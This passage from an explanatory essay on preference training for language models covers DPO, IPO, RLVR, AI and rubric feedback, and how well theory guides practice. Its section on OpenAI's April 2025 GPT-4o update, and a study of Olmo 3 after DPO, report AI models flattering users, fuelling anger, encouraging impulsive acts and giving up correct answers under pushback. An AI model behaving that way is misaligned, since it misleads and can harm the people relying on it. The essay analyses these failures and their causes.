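| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

The last two rows suggest that RLVR does not make the preference stage redundant. Using both was 2.2 points better on average than using RLVR without the preference stage, though each figure comes from a single run. The benefit varied by task. On a set of mathematics problems that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, the models with and without DPO ended up at similar levels. Reinforcement learning did not improve scores on AlpacaEval, where the DPO model stayed ahead throughout.

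This is good evidence for training on pairs, but not for using human judges, because the pairs ranked answers from Qwen3 32B above answers from Qwen3 0.6B and so recorded a difference in ability between the two models. In a related test, further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger departure from RLHF. DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model that outputs a single number, because training one requires extensive human annotation. Rules and test cases still provide the reward when answers are easy to check. When answers are hard to check, they are evaluated against a rubric by a generative reward model, which produces written reasoning before its verdict.

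DeepSeek also replaced the stage in which its previous model, V3.2, had learned from mixed rewards. It now trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then combines more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the experts' probabilities for each token, by minimising

w₁ × KL(π, π_expert 1) + w₂ × KL(π, π_expert 2) + …

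where the weights w reflect the importance of each expert. This stage contains no comparisons and no rewards. If an expert has learned to write in a way that a rubric favours, the final model picks that up from the expert's probabilities.

The Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4 recipes do not use the original form of RLHF, which fits a reward model to large numbers of human comparisons. RLVR replaced it only where a program can check the answer. For chat, advice and writing, judgements by another model, or by the model being trained, replaced human comparisons.

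### From a constitution to scoring rubrics

Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles for judging whether an answer is harmful. The model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers, using one of the principles each time, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

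The method therefore put much of the human judgement about harm into a short text instead of thousands of separate labels. Developers can inspect and change this standard more easily, since they can edit a sentence and generate new labels. But the text doesn't settle every case, and the judging model has to decide the rest using what it learned earlier.

OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, have a similar role. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it starts from the Model Spec's principles and teaches its models to apply them partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The principles and the votes can conflict.

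A rubric is more specific than a constitution because it can list what a good answer to a particular kind of request should include. DeepSeek-V4 also acts as its own judge during training. Reinforcement learning is applied to both its judging and its writing, so that improvements in its reasoning also improve the scores it gives. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes better performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't give the number.

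A model that judges itself may miss its own mistakes. If it wrongly treats a confident tone as a sign of expertise, it will write that way and then reward itself for it. The rubrics and the human annotations are the main protection against this, so a small number of labels could matter a great deal. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no comparison between this judge and a conventional reward model.

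Rubrics may not capture everything a comparison does. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers picked out the better legal answer more often by comparing answers than by scoring them against a rubric, although length probably explained much of the difference. Rubrics can also lead a model to agree with users inappropriately, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with criteria such as empathy. On the other hand, a rubric could reward a model for checking its work, even if annotators dislike reading the extra steps.

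### Human and AI labels compared

Direct comparisons of human and AI labels are rare. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran the best-known one in 2023, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained one policy on human preferences and another on a language model's preferences. People preferred each policy's summaries to an SFT model's about 70% of the time, and had no clear preference between the two policies. The researchers also estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

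That is strong evidence that human labels weren't necessary for this task, but summaries of short posts are fairly easy to judge. The result may not hold where a judge needs expert knowledge or a sense of how an answer will affect someone. The AI judge had also probably learned from earlier human feedback, so the study compared only sources of new labels.

Outsiders cannot easily run the same test on a current model. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent public releases of human comparisons for model training are the HelpSteer datasets, from the Nvidia team that makes the Nemotron models.

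Cost helps explain why so many open projects rely on AI feedback. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks. Teams often throw out much of the first batches while they work out with the supplier what they want. GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. The two figures cover different numbers of labels, so we can't infer a price per comparison from them, but they show how much a team has to commit at the start.

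Speed is another advantage of model judges. Developers want comparisons of answers from the current model or a closely related one, so human labels can go out of date before a labelling contract ends. Llama 2's developers dealt with this by collecting preferences in 14 stages. A model judge can label new answers whenever the model being trained changes. Lambert says much of the other spending on human data now goes towards writing prompts and difficult tasks, which a model judge doesn't do.

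But using a better AI judge isn't always the best way to improve preference data. When the Olmo team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used stronger models to write the answers, the average score after DPO was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older OLMo 2 data. Making the rejected answers worse raised the score to 57.4 with the same judge, so the choice of answers mattered more here than the better judge. The same could be true of human labels. Comparing judges on pairs of answers that are similar in quality might wrongly suggest that the judge doesn't matter.

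### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

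The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the votes probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

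User approval also misled the company when it tested the update. Before release, it gave the new model to a small number of users, and the results were positive on their votes, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

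A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, often moments after they read the answer. OpenAI said in its first post on the episode that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Another possible remedy is to have someone else judge the answer, since a person who didn't write the prompt has less reason to enjoy being agreed with. This would rule out ordinary user votes as training labels. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the question of who should judge.

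The episode shows that optimising for approval can harm a widely used model, but it doesn't show that comparisons by trained annotators have the same effect. OpenAI hasn't said what its main reward signal was. If it came from such annotators, their preferences had kept the flattery under control. OpenAI's explanation is also cautious about causes and doesn't include a version of the update trained without the votes.

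Replacing users with models would still have left a risk of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO, which used no user votes. The researchers asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had a simulated user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

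They traced this to the models that wrote the training pairs. Qwen3 32B gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on the pairs that ranked the larger model's answer above the smaller one's produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels cut that rate to 0.6%. In 15 further runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

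Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 records included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious records barely helped. But a developer can measure how sycophantic the two models are before using them to write preference pairs, which takes far fewer resources than discovering the problem after training.

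## The case for and against theoretical analysis

Theory papers on preference learning usually open with its practical success. Ji and colleagues write that preference-based methods "have played a crucial role in the remarkable success of training large language models", but that their theoretical properties "remain largely unexplored". In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make the same argument: "Despite this practical success, little is known regarding theoretical foundations of these practical methods."

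Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Developers tune language models on preference data, and the results matter to many people.
2. Nobody has a good mathematical account of how this training works.
3. Therefore a mathematical analysis of it is worth having.

The conclusion also requires that developers learn something from analysis this idealised that they would not otherwise learn. Its strong assumptions include fixed features, a handful of possible answers, annotators who follow a known formula, and training that reaches its exact optimum. Developers can also learn by training two models and comparing them, so a theorem has to offer something that this experiment doesn't. Mathematicians may study preference learning for its own sake, in which case they don't need to justify the work by the importance of chatbots.

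We can test the missing premise by asking, for each result, whether the theory came before the practice and whether the practice then changed.

### When every label agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used a proof to predict a fault in DPO and then derived a fix, so their paper is a good test of whether theoretical analysis is useful.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of annotators prefers one answer to another, the gap between the two answers' rewards is log(p / (1 − p)). The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the other by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. As annotators approach unanimity, the gap grows without limit. When they are unanimous, no finite gap fits, and the optimal policy never gives the losing answer. The KL penalty then no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model, however large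 β is.

The table shows this for two answers that the reference model gives equally often. The last column is for identity preference optimisation (IPO), the fix that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose. The two methods measure reward on different scales, so their β values aren't comparable. The relevant comparison is how each column changes.

| Share preferring the better answer | Bradley-Terry reward gap | Better answer's probability, DPO with β = 5 | Better answer's probability, IPO with β = 0.5 |
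|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 55% | 62% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 61% | 69% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 71% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 86% | 73% |
| 100% | no limit | 100% | 73% |

Unanimous labels are common because most datasets have one label per pair. Even with three annotators who each pick the better answer 80% of the time, all three will pick it for 51% of pairs. RLHF is less exposed to the problem because, in practice, the reward model underfits such labels and gives finite scores, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this unintended protection.

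The fix comes from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty. Here p is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to one from the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. But log-odds heavily reward near-certainty, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO uses p itself, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

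To train a model this way, let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by 148. If h goes above 5, training pushes it back down. DPO has no such target. Its loss falls from 0.47 when h is 5 to 0.007 when h is 50, and keeps falling as h grows. IPO also handles split votes sensibly. If three of four annotators prefer an answer, three of the targets are 5 and one is −5, and the squared loss is smallest at their average, 2.5.

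Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers and left language models to future work. In a three-answer test, DPO moved all the probability to the answer that had won its comparisons, at every value of β, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. They call their experiments "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, but that claim is too strong.

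One of the tests also gave a puzzling result. DPO chose an answer that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. IPO chose an answer that beats all three rivals 75% of the time. The paper attributes DPO's choice to the 99% win rate. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, IPO's answer has both more wins and higher average log-odds, so DPO should also choose it at its optimum. The result probably comes from how the researchers ran the test.

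A language model also differs from these toy problems in ways that make the fault less severe. The network shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps. Developers also stop training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge is a partial remedy. The low ranking accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that training often ends far from the optimum at which the penalty disappears.

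In this case theory clearly came first, but practice changed only a little. Researchers now routinely include IPO in comparisons, but Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were trained with DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, trained eight open models with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length, following Tülu 3's recommendation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say their theory is "only useful in practice if an empirical sampled loss function can be derived". IPO meets that condition, but developers also need the new loss to produce better models.

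### Which came first, the theory or the practice

DPO is the clearest success for theory. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the RLHF objective, and many developers adopted it because it let them train on preference pairs without a reward model, which takes less compute. The theoretical prediction that DPO would match RLHF has held up less well, since online training still does better in several experiments.

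OpenAI's researchers were using a KL penalty on language models in 2019, four years before Zhu and colleagues offered pessimism as a reason for it. Developers have kept the penalty rather than replace it with the confidence ranges in the theorem.

The analysis of coverage offers evidence for both sides. Song and colleagues explained a gap between DPO and RLHF that others had already seen, and their analysis led to HyPO, which improved modestly on DPO. But the most practical advice one could draw from the analysis is to collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, and Llama 2's developers were already doing that.

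The impossibility results came before any change in practice, but the tuning recipes of 2025 and 2026 show little sign of their influence. Some developers have moved from rankings to scores, apparently for other reasons, such as DeepSeek's wish to save on human annotation.

DPO's derivation, like those of IPO and HyPO, ended in a formula that developers could use directly in training, which gave it an advantage over the other results. A developer who reads a bound on the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy still has to work out what to do differently.

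### Explanations that arrive after the result

An explanation offered after a success is hard to test, because a theorist can choose assumptions that produce the known result. Ji and colleagues describe their aim as "a theoretical explanation for the empirical successes of preference-based methods", but those successes can't also show that the explanation is right. There is more reason to trust a theory that predicts a result nobody has seen yet.

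Raheja and Pochhi (2026) make a much stronger claim for theory in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Their survey sorts training methods by how they model preferences, how they keep the policy near its starting point, and whether they use offline or online data. They say this framework turns preference learning "from an empirical art into a theoretically grounded discipline" and can predict failures.

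One of their main examples is SimPO, the loss that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer. In the results they compile, SimPO scores 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scores 25.1%, both starting from Llama 3 8B. They attribute the lead to SimPO's length adjustment, its target margin between the two answers, and the absence of a badly calibrated reference model. They recommend SimPO as the default for most developers. But if careful tuning removes the lead, they have explained a difference that the loss did not cause.

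The survey is a convenient map of the methods, but several of its statements don't match the work it draws on:

- It defines the general objective as a function of the policy's log-probability ratios. In the original, Ψ applies to the probability that people prefer an answer, and the KL penalty is a separate term.
- Its IPO loss, (βh − 1)², is smallest when h is 1/β, which is twice the original target. A developer who copies the formula without changing β will train a model to move twice as far.
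- It attributes DPO's overfitting to a KL constraint that holds at the optimum but not on the way there. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that with unanimous labels, the constraint fails at the optimum itself.
- For reinforcement learning, it gives the over-optimisation curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for picking the best of n samples.
- It says online methods need less coverage because they can explore good answers missing from the data. Song and colleagues' proof instead depends on measuring the KL penalty on fresh samples, with a reward model that still comes from offline data.

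Raheja and Pochhi also give conflicting explanations for mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. They blame it on a KL penalty that is too strong in one passage and on one that is too weak in another. Only the second explanation fits the standard objective, since a very strong penalty keeps the policy at the reference model. These errors don't discredit the original theorems, but a developer who relies on a summary of the theory may get advice that the theory doesn't support.

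### Bounds too loose to plan with

The second complaint is that the constants in the bounds are too large. Even under favourable assumptions, Zhu and colleagues' bound required more than a thousand times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues used to train a useful reward model, so a developer can't use such a bound to set a labelling budget.

Newer results have the same weakness. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how often DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most

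√2 × √(excess loss)

where the excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor. To guarantee an accuracy within 1 percentage point of the best, the excess would have to be at most 0.00005, when an untrained policy has a loss of 0.69. An excess of 0.01 guarantees only that the accuracy is within 14 points. The formula comes from standard learning theory, as Wills and colleagues say, and the actual shortfall may be much smaller than the bound.

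Treating the loss as the thing to minimise is also a problem. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) trained models of several sizes with DPO under many settings and found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark scores. A theorem that guarantees a low loss may therefore be a poor guide to which model a developer should release, even if its constants are small.

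### Comparisons of losses after tuning

Experiments that tune each loss before comparing them are the hardest evidence for theorists to answer. The best recent example is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, in which Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses for training directly on preference pairs, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, repeated part of the work on Mistral 7B, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates in each setting. They conclude that many reported advantages disappear, and that after tuning, "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO".

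In theory, IPO and DPO behave very differently when labels are unanimous. One likely reason the difference is small in practice is that developers already control how far the model moves by other means. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found that the best runs tended to use the smallest learning rates tried, along with fairly weak KL penalties. It suggests that a developer can either take small steps or hold the model close to its starting point, and that doing both may restrict it too much. A small learning rate would then provide much of the restraint that IPO's target was meant to provide.

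Spangher and colleagues, at Google Research and KAIST, used more than 3,500 training runs to compare 17 algorithms, and placed both IPO and DPO in the top group. This is weaker evidence that the two are equal than the number of runs suggests, because the final test used 200 prompts and a model judge that was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, a true difference of 10 points between two win rates would appear as 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the two results vary independently. The models also had only 2 billion parameters, and the study used an online version of DPO, which may avoid some of the problems that IPO was designed to fix.

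*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) makes the most sceptical claim, that the returns from designing new losses are negligible and "the community should invest less in new loss functions". In 100 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of 19 alternatives was significantly better than ordinary DPO at school mathematics.

The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Li used each method's default settings, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings do not transfer between datasets. The significance test was also so strict that the highest-scoring alternative failed it despite leading DPO by 4.1 points, although Li says the design had an 80% chance of detecting differences of one point. The preference pairs came from models answering mathematics questions, so the study also provides little evidence about human taste.

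Model size also changed the ranking of the methods. In a separate comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, IPO scored 3.2 points higher than DPO, and SimPO was the worst of the methods that train on existing preference data. At 7 billion, IPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO, and SimPO was the best, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. SimPO beat the weakest preference method at that size by 5.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point.

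Gorbatovski and colleagues did find that one distinction mattered. Pairwise losses did better than pointwise losses, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Pairwise losses, such as DPO and IPO, depend only on the gap between two answers' scores, while pointwise losses separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's. The researchers attribute the pairwise advantage to prompt-specific biases. If something about a prompt adds 2 to both answers' scores, a pairwise loss doesn't change, but a pointwise loss penalizes the rejected answer's higher score.

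Gorbatovski and colleagues used simple algebra to improve ORPO, a loss that adds an SFT term to a preference term so that developers can do both stages at once. They showed that the preference term already includes the SFT loss, and guessed that the extra term was unnecessary. Models did better with a separate SFT stage followed by training on the preference term alone, with a β setting added. This is theory on a small scale, but it led to a prediction about a real training method, which an experiment confirmed.

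### What more data cannot fix

The case for theory is stronger when a developer needs to know why a preference model has stopped improving. The developer might buy more comparisons, train a larger network, or conclude that the approach is wrong. Training runs alone may not show which response is right.

Wills and colleagues separate these causes mathematically. Let f(a,b) be the log-odds that people prefer answer a to answer b, and take the sum around three answers:

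f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a)

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards, so the log-odds of a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a always sum to zero. Suppose instead that a beats b 73% of the time, b beats c 73% of the time, and a beats c 95% of the time. The log-odds are then about 1, 1 and −3, which sum to −1. These preferences contain no cycle, and a is clearly the best response. But given the first two win rates, Bradley-Terry requires a to beat c 88% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three.

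Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average of the squared sum over random triples. It is zero only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove an upper limit on the lowest excess loss that DPO can reach, with one term for the limits of the network and another for the triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first term arbitrarily small but doesn't change the second. If the preferences and scores stay within fixed bounds, the excess loss is also at least a fixed positive multiple of the triangle-curl. When the triangle-curl is above zero, more comparisons would then only bring the model closer to the wrong win rates.

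This gives researchers something specific to measure, but it requires many judgements. With 400 votes on each of three evenly split pairs, or 1,200 judgements for one set of three answers, the sum would have a standard error of about 0.17. Most existing datasets can't supply even one such set. A model judge could provide the votes cheaply, but they would reflect the model's preferences rather than people's. Wills and colleagues also warn that their accuracy measure doesn't fully measure the quality of a model's answers, so even a large triangle-curl might not matter much to users.

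### When trial and error is expensive or blind

Trial and error works best when each run takes little compute and failures are visible. Spangher and colleagues used more than 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips to compare 2-billion-parameter models. No developer would repeat such a search with a leading model, and Li's reversals suggest that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Mahadik and colleagues found that even the best learning rate changes with model size.

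This is less of an advantage for theory than it appears, because most of the theorems don't include model size. A developer can't use them to predict whether SimPO will overtake DPO at 7 billion parameters. Mahadik and colleagues offer a more practical way to save money: using intermediate checkpoints as an early guide to which settings will do well.

Theory is more useful when the test omits the same information as the training data. Developers commonly evaluate a model by asking people or a judge which of two answers is better, but not how much better. If training has sacrificed an answer that matters greatly to a few people for one that many slightly prefer, the model will still score well, even if the evaluation includes ten times as many users. The distortion theorems identify this loss, which win rates can't reveal.

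OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which did well in user tests before its release, shows how serious a related mistake can be. No theorem predicted that update, and short-term approval is a different problem from unequal stakes. But in both cases, more votes of the same kind would have made the developer more confident in the wrong model. A developer who understands this has a reason to collect a different kind of evidence before release, such as ratings of how much an answer helped or reports from users weeks later.
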